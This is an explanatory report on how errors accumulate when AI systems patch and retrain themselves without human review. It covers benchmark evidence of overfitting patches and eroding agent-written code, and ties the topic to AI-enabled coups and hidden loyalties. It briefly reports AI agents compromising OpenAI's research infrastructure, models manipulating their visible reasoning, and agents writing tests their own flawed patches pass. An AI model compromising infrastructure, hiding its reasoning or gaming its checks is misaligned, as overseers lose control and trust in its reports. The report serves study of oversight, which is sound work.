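# Degradation and error accumulation in AI systems that maintain and retrain themselves without human review

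## What unattended maintenance and retraining involve

AI systems in service need regular maintenance. Engineers fix faults in the code, adapt it to new cameras or operating systems, and retrain the models on recent data, because a model trained on last year's data loses accuracy as conditions change. During 2025 and 2026, AI took over a growing share of this work at the largest technology companies. In an unattended system, AI does all of it, and no human reviews the patches (code changes that fix faults), the retraining or the deployment (putting a new version into service).

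Degradation is the gradual loss of accuracy or reliability over many such updates. One cause is error accumulation, in which uncaught mistakes stay in the system and later changes build on them. How fast this happens and whether software can catch the mistakes as well as a person could are engineering questions. They also matter politically, because a government that wants to replace police or soldiers with software and machines may also want to do without the engineers who maintain them.

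### The maintenance loop

In a hypothetical city, cameras at automated checkpoints on the main roads photograph everyone who passes. Face-recognition software compares each picture with a watch list, and a second model combines the result with the person's travel record to produce a risk score. If the score is above a certain level, dispatch software sends an automated patrol. The network has no staff. AI makes 20 changes a week to the code and retrains the models once a month.

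The loop begins with the checkpoint network running and logging its pictures, scores and dispatches. In an ordinary organisation, an engineer has chosen what to log, and someone occasionally checks a sample to find out who the people in the pictures really were. These checks provide ground truth, the correct answer for a case, obtained independently of the model. The checkpoint network has only its log and no ground truth to check it against.

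Monitoring software compares this week's figures with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they drop. Suppose the number of face recognition matches at the northern gate halves in January. The cause could be a dirty lens, winter scarves, or wanted people learning to take another road. Each calls for a different response, and in the last case there is no software fault to fix. A human reviewer can go to the gate and look, but an AI working without one has to infer the cause from the data it already has.

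Next the AI writes a patch or retrains a model. Someone reviewing a patch reads the changed lines and asks what they are for. For example, lowering the threshold for a match would bring the northern gate's numbers back up regardless of why they fell, so an experienced engineer would want to know the cause before agreeing. Retraining leaves few lines to read, so the reviewer mostly checks the data, including which records went in, who labelled them, and whether something odd happened in the month they cover.

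Automated tests then run on the new version, mainly to catch regressions, which are changes that break behaviour that worked before. A person who knows what the tests leave out can reject a change that passes all of them.

If the tests pass, the new version goes into service, often at a few sites first, with a rollback ready (an automatic return to the earlier version if the new one fails a check). The reviewer decides whether and when to deploy, and can stop the whole process. OpenAI used that power in July 2026 after its staff discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company shut down the service on which training ran, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release. A rollback could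 not have done this, because it responds to failures in a single version, and the problem was in the process that produced the versions.

### How faults add up

Most of the checkpoint network's 20 weekly changes will work as intended. Suppose that 1% introduce a fault that no test or alarm detects at the time. This rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and doesn't come from a real system. At 1,040 changes a year, the network would gain about ten such faults annually.

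How many are live on a given day depends on how long each one lasts. Queueing theorists call the relation Little's law:

faults live at one time = faults arriving per year × average lifetime of a fault in years

If a fault lasts two months on average before some later change repairs it, the network carries about 1.7 faults at a time (10.4 a year × 1/6 of a year). That number is the same in the tenth year as in the first. If nothing ever repairs the faults, the network carries ten after one year and 104 after ten. Errors therefore accumulate only when they arrive faster than repairs remove them. A system can keep making new mistakes without getting worse, so anyone arguing that unattended systems must decay has to show that repairs fail to keep up, not just that AI makes mistakes.

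Fault removal can partly fail. The network may be able to find and fix only eight faults a year, in which case the backlog grows by 2.4 faults a year without limit. Or most faults may be easy to find, but a few may not affect anything the monitoring software measures. The table shows both cases with the same 10.4 new faults a year.

| What happens to faults | Live after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
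|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs remove all of them, after two months on average | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Repairs remove nine in ten after two months; one in ten stays for good | 2.6 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| Repairs remove at most eight a year | 2.4 | 12 | 24 |
| Repairs remove none | 10.4 | 52 | 104 |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a system without people. Faults awaiting repair outnumber permanent ones for the first year and a half. After that, most faults are permanent, and by definition these don't show up in the network's own figures. The network would therefore look about as healthy in year ten as in year one by its own measurements.

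Human review reduces both terms of the product, because reviewers reject some bad changes before they arrive and engineers who notice odd behaviour shorten a fault's life. If removing people doubled the fault rate to 2% and lengthened the average lifetime to six months, the network would carry an average of 10.4 live faults, six times as many as before, though the number would still be stable. Faster repair would have the opposite effect. AI that found and repaired each fault within a day would keep the average far below one, which no human team could match on 20 changes a week, but speed helps only with faults that something detects.

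The count also gives every fault equal weight, although an error that garbles a timestamp in the log matters less than one that sends patrols to the wrong address. The arithmetic suits code better than models. A patch usually either contains a given fault or does not, but each monthly retraining slightly changes how the model handles every face, so there may be no single fault to count or repair.

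### What a ruler would gain

Rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a broad workforce for economic output, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their effect, and the ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped in the takeover.

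The paper's argument, published in April 2025, assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. The paper describes this as far beyond the AI of the time, but adds that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. It doesn't predict that these systems would be loyal to one person by default, since military systems would face pressure to follow the law. Its main concern is that robots bought in a rush during a time of tension could learn to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first.

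Degradation matters much more for holding power than for seizing it. Seizing power can take days, and the authors observe that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. At 10.4 faults a year, the checkpoint network would average about 0.2 faults in a week, so slow decay would hardly affect a coup. Holding power takes years, and the authors suggest that coup leaders might do so indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals. The machines would then have to keep working and obeying through a very long series of patches and retrainings. If that upkeep needs engineers, the ruler still depends on people who can refuse, though on fewer of them.

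The report's account of secret loyalties relies on a similar assumption. These are hidden allegiances that a company's head might have AI build into the next generation of systems, which would then build them into the one after. This works only if the loyalties persist through every generation. An error introduced in one generation can be passed on in the same way.

### How much human review remained in late 2026

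No major AI company had completely withdrawn human review by the end of 2026, although AI was writing most of the code by then. The Decoder reported that AI generated 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It concluded that some components were becoming automated but humans remained involved.

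However, human involvement is broader than review. An engineer may steer an agent at the start and then barely read its output. A reviewer may also check a change before deployment even if the agent needed no steering to make it.

OpenAI reports a similar pattern in its own work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. People still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to grade the tasks and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This is reasonable for measuring productivity, but the resulting figures provide little evidence about faults that nobody noticed.

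By November, the share of work that agents completed unaided had risen for some tasks and stayed low for others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An unattended system needs to both monitor and repair itself, and by these figures agents are much better at monitoring.

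Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has gone further than others in its public statements about the loop. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reported that agents there also control part of the computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next model. The laboratory has not disclosed how large that part is. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own, and said that humans would continue to oversee it.

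Two pressures are nonetheless weakening human review. The first is time. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI has sped up the writing of code so much that reviewing it has become the next bottleneck. A company in a hurry therefore has an obvious reason to skip review, although Amazon has gone back to requiring sign-off by senior engineers. The second pressure is that reviewers can see less. Many rely on the reasoning that an AI model writes out as it works, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that this reasoning is becoming less dependable. The newest models can manipulate it, and they can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any.

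These companies are an imperfect guide to what a ruler could do. Keeping a checkpoint network running is more routine than inventing the next frontier model, so the network probably needs people less than the companies do. But the companies have the strongest models and engineers on hand when something goes wrong, and they still chose to keep people involved at the point of deployment.

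## Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Once people stop reviewing changes, automated tests become the main safeguard against bad patches reaching the running checkpoint network. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. No set of tests covers every input, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every available test. A correct patch makes the software behave as intended on every input it will receive, including untested ones. An overfitting patch is plausible but wrong on some untested inputs.

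Overfitting is different from contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, separate the two because they need different remedies. New tasks solve contamination, while overfitting requires better checks. A model that has memorized the right fix gets an inflated score but still writes correct code, and a model can overfit weak tests on a bug it has never seen. The checkpoint network's code is private, so its AI has no memorized fixes to reuse, and overfitting is the greater concern.

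### A fix that fits only its test

Suppose the network's risk score depends partly on how long a traveller takes between two gates. The code stores times as minutes after midnight and subtracts the earlier from the later. This goes wrong for anyone travelling past midnight. A trip from 23:50 (minute 1,430) to 00:10 (minute 10) comes out as minus 1,420 minutes instead of 20. The AI notices the negative number, writes a test that expects 20 for this trip, and patches the code. Here are two patches it might write:

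```python
# Overfitting patch
def minutes_between(earlier, later):
    if earlier == 1430 and later == 10:
        return 20
    return later - earlier

# Correct patch
def minutes_between(earlier, later):
    return (later - earlier) % 1440
```

The correct patch takes the remainder after division by 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, which gives the right answer for any trip shorter than 24 hours. Both patches pass the new test and all the older tests of daytime trips. But for a trip from 23:40 to 00:20, the overfitting patch still gives minus 1,400 minutes instead of 40. A person reading the patch would see the problem at once, while the tests would fail only if they included a second trip past midnight.

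Real overfitting patches are usually less blatant. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe one for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points and wrongly reported that they had imaginary coordinates. The human developers fixed the check for imaginary coordinates, whereas the AI's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted points that had imaginary coordinates.

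The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues recount that in 2015 Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from early repair programs and found some that passed the tests but broke the software. In one set-up, the patched program was used to help check its own test results. In the same year, Smith and colleagues checked patches against independently written tests that the repair programs had not used. They found overfitting in these patches and in patches by novice human programmers.

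### How often plausible patches are wrong

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the project's code and writes a patch, which the benchmark checks with tests the agent has not seen. Wang and colleagues re-examined 877 patches written by three AI tools. All the patches had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had vetted.

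SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed for their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's complete tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find inputs on which the AI's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently, and it found some for 260 patches (29.6%).

A difference is not always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. At that rate, about 74 of the 260 would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the complete tests without showing up in the comparison, which brings the total to 97, or 11% of all the patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that weak tests inflated the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, since the estimate counts none of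 the undecided cases as wrong. Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions that solved the reported problem but broke something else.

The checkpoint network could easily run all its tests on every patch, which would remove the equivalent of those 68. By the same extrapolation, about 4% of the remaining patches would still be wrong. At 1,040 changes a year, that makes about 40 undetected faults a year, four times as many as the 1% rate assumed earlier. This estimate is rough. The tools date from early 2025 or before, and routine maintenance may be easier than fixing the bugs in SWE-bench. But the projects in SWE-bench are well maintained, with tests that people wrote, and the network's tests might be worse.

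The network could not use the researchers' second method to find these faults, because that method compares each patch with a human fix. Wu and colleagues point out that a new bug in a live system has no human fix yet.

### When the same model writes the patch and the tests

A new bug rarely comes with a test, so agents often write their own. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) counted how often a patch passed the agent's own test but failed the project's tests. This happened on 17–26% of the tasks that SWE-agent patched. For Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, the figure was 4–5%, so the design of the agent matters as well as the model.

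In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) let models keep revising their patches for 449 tasks until the patches passed AI-written tests, then checked the results against hidden tests written by human developers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. Revision got another 22 patches to pass the AI-written tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden ones. This raised the overfitting rate, the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests, to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

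Revision resolved a net five more issues, fewer than the remaining eight patches suggest, because one of the eight had been right before revision and two other patches went from right to wrong. A company with reviewers might accept that trade. It is much worse in an unattended system, where nothing would keep the 14 bad patches out of service after revision. Before revision, they were failing a test and would have stayed out.

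Even when the model could not see the tests and was told only whether it had passed, more than half of the newly passing patches failed the held-out tests.

In their November 2026 audit, Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies of how people and programs judge patches. They propose recording five kinds of evidence whenever someone claims a patch is correct. In the table, "oracle" means the source of a test's expected answer.

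| Kind of evidence | What it covers | For the midnight patch |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and whether the agent saw them or their results | The AI wrote the new test and patched the code to pass it |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and functions the tests cover | One trip past midnight |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected answers come from | The AI worked out the 20 minutes itself |
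| Execution integrity | Whether the tests really ran, without skips or hidden errors | The network's own test log |
| Label adjudication | Who settles doubtful cases, and by what rule | Nobody |

When one model writes both the patch and the test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose the AI had decided that the negative number meant the two gate records were in the wrong order. It would remove the minus sign and write a test that expects 1,420 minutes. The patch would pass, and the network would record a 20-minute trip as taking almost a day. More tests from the same model could repeat the mistake, but the patch would fail a test written by someone who knew the trip took 20 minutes.

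A pass therefore shows only that the code matches the model's understanding of the task. Researchers do not yet know how much of the measured overfitting comes from such shared misunderstandings. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate weak patches from weak tests, and Wu and colleagues call for experiments that vary which model writes the patch and which writes the tests. They also warn that two models with different names may share training data and interpretations, a problem that also arises with AI reviewers.

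### What human reviewers reject

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, look for more than passing tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests.

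That figure allows for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. The same maintainers judged 47 human patches that their projects had merged and accepted only 68% of them, so the figure treats 68% as a full score. The maintainers rejected some AI patches for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, but they rejected many for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so "about half" is not the share of patches that malfunctioned.

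*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of objection into automated tests. Its 303 repair tasks use requirements from real code reviews, for example that an error message must name the data type that caused it. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement. Four models produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, and 221 of these (34%) broke the requirement, even though the agents were given it in writing. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, broke it in 29.5% of its working fixes. Without the written requirement, the figure was 45.4%.

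Some of what a reviewer contributes can therefore be written down as rules, and agents do better with the rules than without them. But someone first has to think of each rule, usually after seeing a patch that needs it. He et al. built their tasks around such requirements, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary maintenance.

### Feedback, stricter tests and newer models

The agents in the maintainers' trial had only one attempt at each task. A human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The agents might have had many more patches accepted if they had done the same, so the result does not establish a limit on what AI can do. An unattended system would benefit much less from further attempts, because it has no maintainer to write comments. Its agents would have to learn from test results, as in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues.

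Adding tests helps. Ceka and colleagues found that agents solved a markedly smaller share of issues with two to five tests for the bug than of issues with at most one, although the two groups were similarly difficult. They take this as a sign that extra tests block spurious fixes. But stricter tests also reject valid fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, and others cover so little that incomplete fixes pass. Human engineers identified low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review process that relied mostly on AI agents did so in 4.1%.

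Over-strict checking can reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues report that, across ten repair tools, one automatic filter reduced the number of cases in which the top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127. In the checkpoint network, each valid fix that a filter rejects leaves a known fault in service for longer.

Newer models do better, though not well enough to make review unnecessary. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source maintainers set the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. This catches tests that check nothing, but it would not catch the mistaken midnight test, because the original code returns minus 1,420 and the test requires 1,420, so the test fails as it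 should.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) had tested by October. It scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5% on the harder version 2.0, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8%. A patch that breaks any essential condition scores zero, and acceptable patches can still lose points for quality, so the share of acceptable patches is at least as high as the score. Among other faults, the benchmark checks for patches that fix a bug in one place but leave it in a parallel piece of code. People miss things too, and Cognition's audits often found overlooked cases in the projects' own fixes. An AI agent found a security hole in one of those fixes.

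A higher benchmark score may also change little in practice. US export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and the best model still available scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the interruption to compare how often projects merged pull requests from Fable 5's users and from developers who had never used it, and found that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. However, people decide what to merge, so merge rates measure whether code is correct only indirectly.

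Some defects have no effect when the patch is applied. Lu and colleagues asked models to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, so no test of the program's current behaviour would fail. The warning would split only when a later change sent the function's output somewhere else.

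## How faults build up when AI keeps changing its own code

The checkpoint network's AI would soon be working mostly on code it had already changed. Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that an earlier shortcut adds to later changes. Some of this debt is messy code, which works but is hard to change. If an agent copies the travel-time calculation into five files, every later fix has to be made in all five. The rest is code that gives wrong results. If the overfitting midnight patch is still in use, an agent that later adds average travel times will base them on wrong numbers, however tidy the code is.

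Software can measure how messy code is, so an unattended system could at least monitor this. Broken behaviour is more dangerous because it includes the faults that the system's tests miss.

### Starting from the agent's own changes

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to isolate the effect of inherited code. It contains 100 episodes from 50 open-source Python projects, and each episode is a sequence of three tasks based on real changes from a project's history. Agents do the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier code. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stay the same, so a consistent difference must come from the inherited code. Five coding tools, each running on both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash,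 produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work, and all ten combinations of tool and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

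The gap widens if success also requires the tests from all earlier tasks to pass. By that standard, agents succeeded on 33.6% of tasks when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when starting from their own, a gap of 14.0 points. The table groups the tasks by the state of the code the agent had left for itself.

| State of the agent's own code before the task | Tasks | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Change in solving the new task alone |
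|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points (within chance) |

About two-thirds of the tasks began with failures inherited from the agent's earlier work, and the agents almost never repaired them. The 1.9% partly reflects the researchers' definition of success, which counts an inherited failure against the agent until something fixes it. But broken code also hurt performance in the last column, which covers only the new task. This disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed its earlier tests.

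Not all "inherited failures" are regressions. In 28% of them, the agent had made no valid change in the preceding task, so the behaviour had never worked. The 647 clean cases were also easier, since agents starting from the developers' code succeeded more often on them. The finding that agents can safely build on their own working code therefore comes mainly from tasks well within their ability.

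### How one fault becomes two

One episode comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, which are files listing the lines that a change adds and removes. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string of text. The human developers wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file, which keeps the newline character at the end of each line. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the string into lines instead, which removes those characters. A two-line example shows the difference:

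```python
text = "-old line\n+new line\n"
list(StringIO(text))    # ['-old line\n', '+new line\n']
text.splitlines()       # ['-old line', '+new line']
```

The agent's version failed the hidden tests, but the agent never saw the result. The next task was to let the library's main class accept strings directly. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used the wrapper and passed. When it started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting it found there and failed again, leaving the library with the same fault in two places.

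Pan and colleagues recommend that agents rerun the tests of all earlier tasks after every change, which the checkpoint network could easily do. But in the experiment, the hidden tests covered behaviour that the agents could not check. The network would have the same problem with an overfitting patch, which passes the network's own tests despite being faulty. Rerunning those tests would not reveal the fault, and later agents could copy it.

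This changes the earlier arithmetic, which assumed a steady 10.4 new faults a year. If each live fault causes *b* further faults a year and lasts *T* years on average, Little's law gives:

faults live at one time = (10.4 + *b* × faults live at one time) × *T* = 10.4*T* / (1 − *bT*)

A reasonable guess for *b* is 1, because Pan and colleagues found 7.6 extra failures per 100 tasks, and at that rate 13 changes a year built on a faulty piece of code would produce about one extra failure. With *b* at 1 and faults lasting two months, the network has 2.1 faults at a time instead of 1.7, a small difference. But once *bT* reaches 1, each fault causes at least one more before anything repairs it, and the number of faults grows without limit, as in an epidemic.

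Faults that nothing detects are always past that threshold. In the earlier case, where one fault in ten is permanent, the network would have about 29 faults after ten years instead of 12. The true value of *b* is unknown, and it would be lower for faults in code that agents rarely touch.

### Longer sequences of changes

Three tasks are very few compared with the network's 1,040 changes a year. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of work on each. Each task starts with an old version of a real Python project, and the goal is to reach a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) ahead. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them.

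The benchmark scores the code after each round by how many tests it passes:

- If the code passes at least as many tests as at the start, the score is the share of the gap to the target version that the agents have closed.
- If it passes fewer, the score is negative and equals the share of the original passes that the agents have lost.

Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the target version 150. Code that passes 125 scores 0.5, and code that passes 90 scores −0.1. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

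EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* × score*ᵢ* / Σ γ^*i*

Here *i* is the round number, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three rounds has the same plain average as one that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With γ = 2, the improving agent gets 0.49 and the declining one gets 0.31.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often each model got through a whole task without a regression. Most did so in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, although each regression tended to break fewer tests. The researchers suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

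These rates are probably worse than a well-designed unattended system would have. The agents were not allowed to run tests, so they could not catch a regression before handing over the code. A separate program ran the tests after each round, which let agents repair some of the damage later. The checkpoint network would run its tests before deployment and reject a version that failed.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure and found a much larger decline. It divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, with 9 to 23 per project. Models scored above 80% when every milestone started from the developers' code. When agents had to continue from their own code, the best result was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The agents kept adding features at a nearly constant rate while regressions accumulated, so an operator who looked only at new features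 would have seen little wrong.

That drop is a fair measure of how badly the software works, but it overstates how many separate mistakes need repair. The average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour, so one bad change can break many tests and keep them failing at every later milestone. The agents' habits also mattered. Those that kept editing the same files and rarely ran tests had the worst results.

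### How the structure of the code declines

Broken behaviour accounts for most of the harm in SWE-Maintain, but agents also leave messier code. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and then extended them as new requirements arrived, through 196 stages in all. The agents chose their own designs and never saw the tests. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of stages, and no model got through every stage of any program.

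The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if". Each function gets a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

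erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the network's risk-score function has 64 lines and a complexity of 12, which gives it a mass of 96. Four smaller functions each have 16 lines and a complexity of 4, which gives each a mass of 16. Erosion is 96/160, or 60%. If an agent adds rules for lorries to the risk-score function, and it grows to 100 lines and a complexity of 20, erosion rises to 200/264, or 76%. If the agent puts the rules in a fifth small function instead, erosion falls to 55%.

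Agents usually took the first course. Erosion rose in 77% of their runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one shared function would have been enough.

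Human code erodes too, but less. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories and found an average erosion of 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which they could measure it. Hobby projects scored about the same as major ones, so popularity does not explain the gap. The agents' erosion also grew five times as fast per step, but that comparison is weaker because a step for an agent was a new set of requirements, while a step for a human project was the interval between two sampled commits.

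Prompts asking for better code helped mainly at the outset. One listed bad habits to avoid, and another told the agent to plan first and tidy up afterwards. With the list of bad habits, average erosion was 34–58% lower across three OpenAI models, but in most cases the code still deteriorated at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last. The two prompts raised costs by 12% on average and slightly reduced the share of stages at which every test passed.

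### Whether messy code causes later failures

Orlanski and colleagues found that code structure gets worse, while Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage in building on agent-written code that passed its earlier tests. These findings can both be true if messy structure does little to stop an agent from succeeding, as the SlopCodeBench data suggest. The correlation between a program's erosion and the agent's pass rate at the next stage was −0.018, practically zero. Erosion predicted the cost of the next stage somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.167. Program length was a better predictor of both pass rate and cost.

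In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared a clean and a messy version of six code repositories, with both versions of each behaving identically. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version. The model did equally well on both, but on the clean code it used 7–8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells software for finding messy code, so finding no effect on success did not serve their employer's interests.

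One experiment found that agent-written code can be harder for agents to work on than human code, even when it passes the same tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted a further task on either the rewritten or the original human code. They did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The average loss was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

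Standard measures of complexity did not explain the losses in this experiment either. The clearest warning sign in the rewritten code was a small change in how it checked its input or handled errors, such as returning an empty value instead of stopping with an error, as the original would have. When only one of the two versions led to success, such a change raised the odds by a factor of 1.83 that it was the human version. The existing tests missed these changes in behaviour, which are closer to broken behaviour than to messy structure. An AI judge traced the failed test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the other failures remain unexplained.

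In a second SWE-Maintain episode, an agent's code passed its tests but caused failures later. The task was to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, work under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next. But code that the developers added later relied on the shared names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on a task unrelated to those names. A codebase written entirely by AI might have avoided this failure, since the later code would not have relied on the developers' fix.

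The structure of code could matter more over years than it does in these experiments. Half the SWE-Maintain projects have fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, and no SlopCodeBench program goes through more than eight stages, though the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. An agent that can follow a function of 240 lines may be unable to follow one of several thousand. None of these experiments had human programmers take over the agents' code, and a ruler whose network had failed would need people who could read that code.

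### Results from newer models

Newer models do better at sustained maintenance. In SWE-CI, each provider's later models always scored higher than its earlier ones, and those released in 2026 improved the most. Scores also rose between generations in SWE-Milestone, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36% when both ran in Claude Code.

Scores have risen more slowly on SlopCodeBench than on single tasks. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra as passing all current and earlier tests at 16.3% of stages, only slightly above GPT-5.5's 14.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 13.3%. On the single-task benchmark Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, which Snorkel AI (2026) describes as a 40% improvement on Opus 4.8. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because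 one unrepaired mistake at an early stage of SlopCodeBench causes every later stage to fail. However, unrepaired mistakes also carry forward when a system maintains its own code unattended.

The newest models can write better-structured code at high effort, but it is still more eroded than the human average of 0.34. At the highest effort setting listed, erosion was 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.50 for Opus 5.5 and 0.47 for Fable 5.1. Astra's share of redundant lines, 16%, was below the human average of 19%. Opus 5.5's erosion was much higher, at 0.70, on the medium setting. Its higher setting cost four times as much per stage, and slightly fewer stages passed all their tests. The leaderboard averages results over whole runs, so it does not show whether the newer models' code also deteriorates more slowly.

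## Why a change in one component breaks others

A good enough test of a single piece of code would catch most of the faults described so far. But a system with machine-learning models can also fail when every component works as it should when tested alone.

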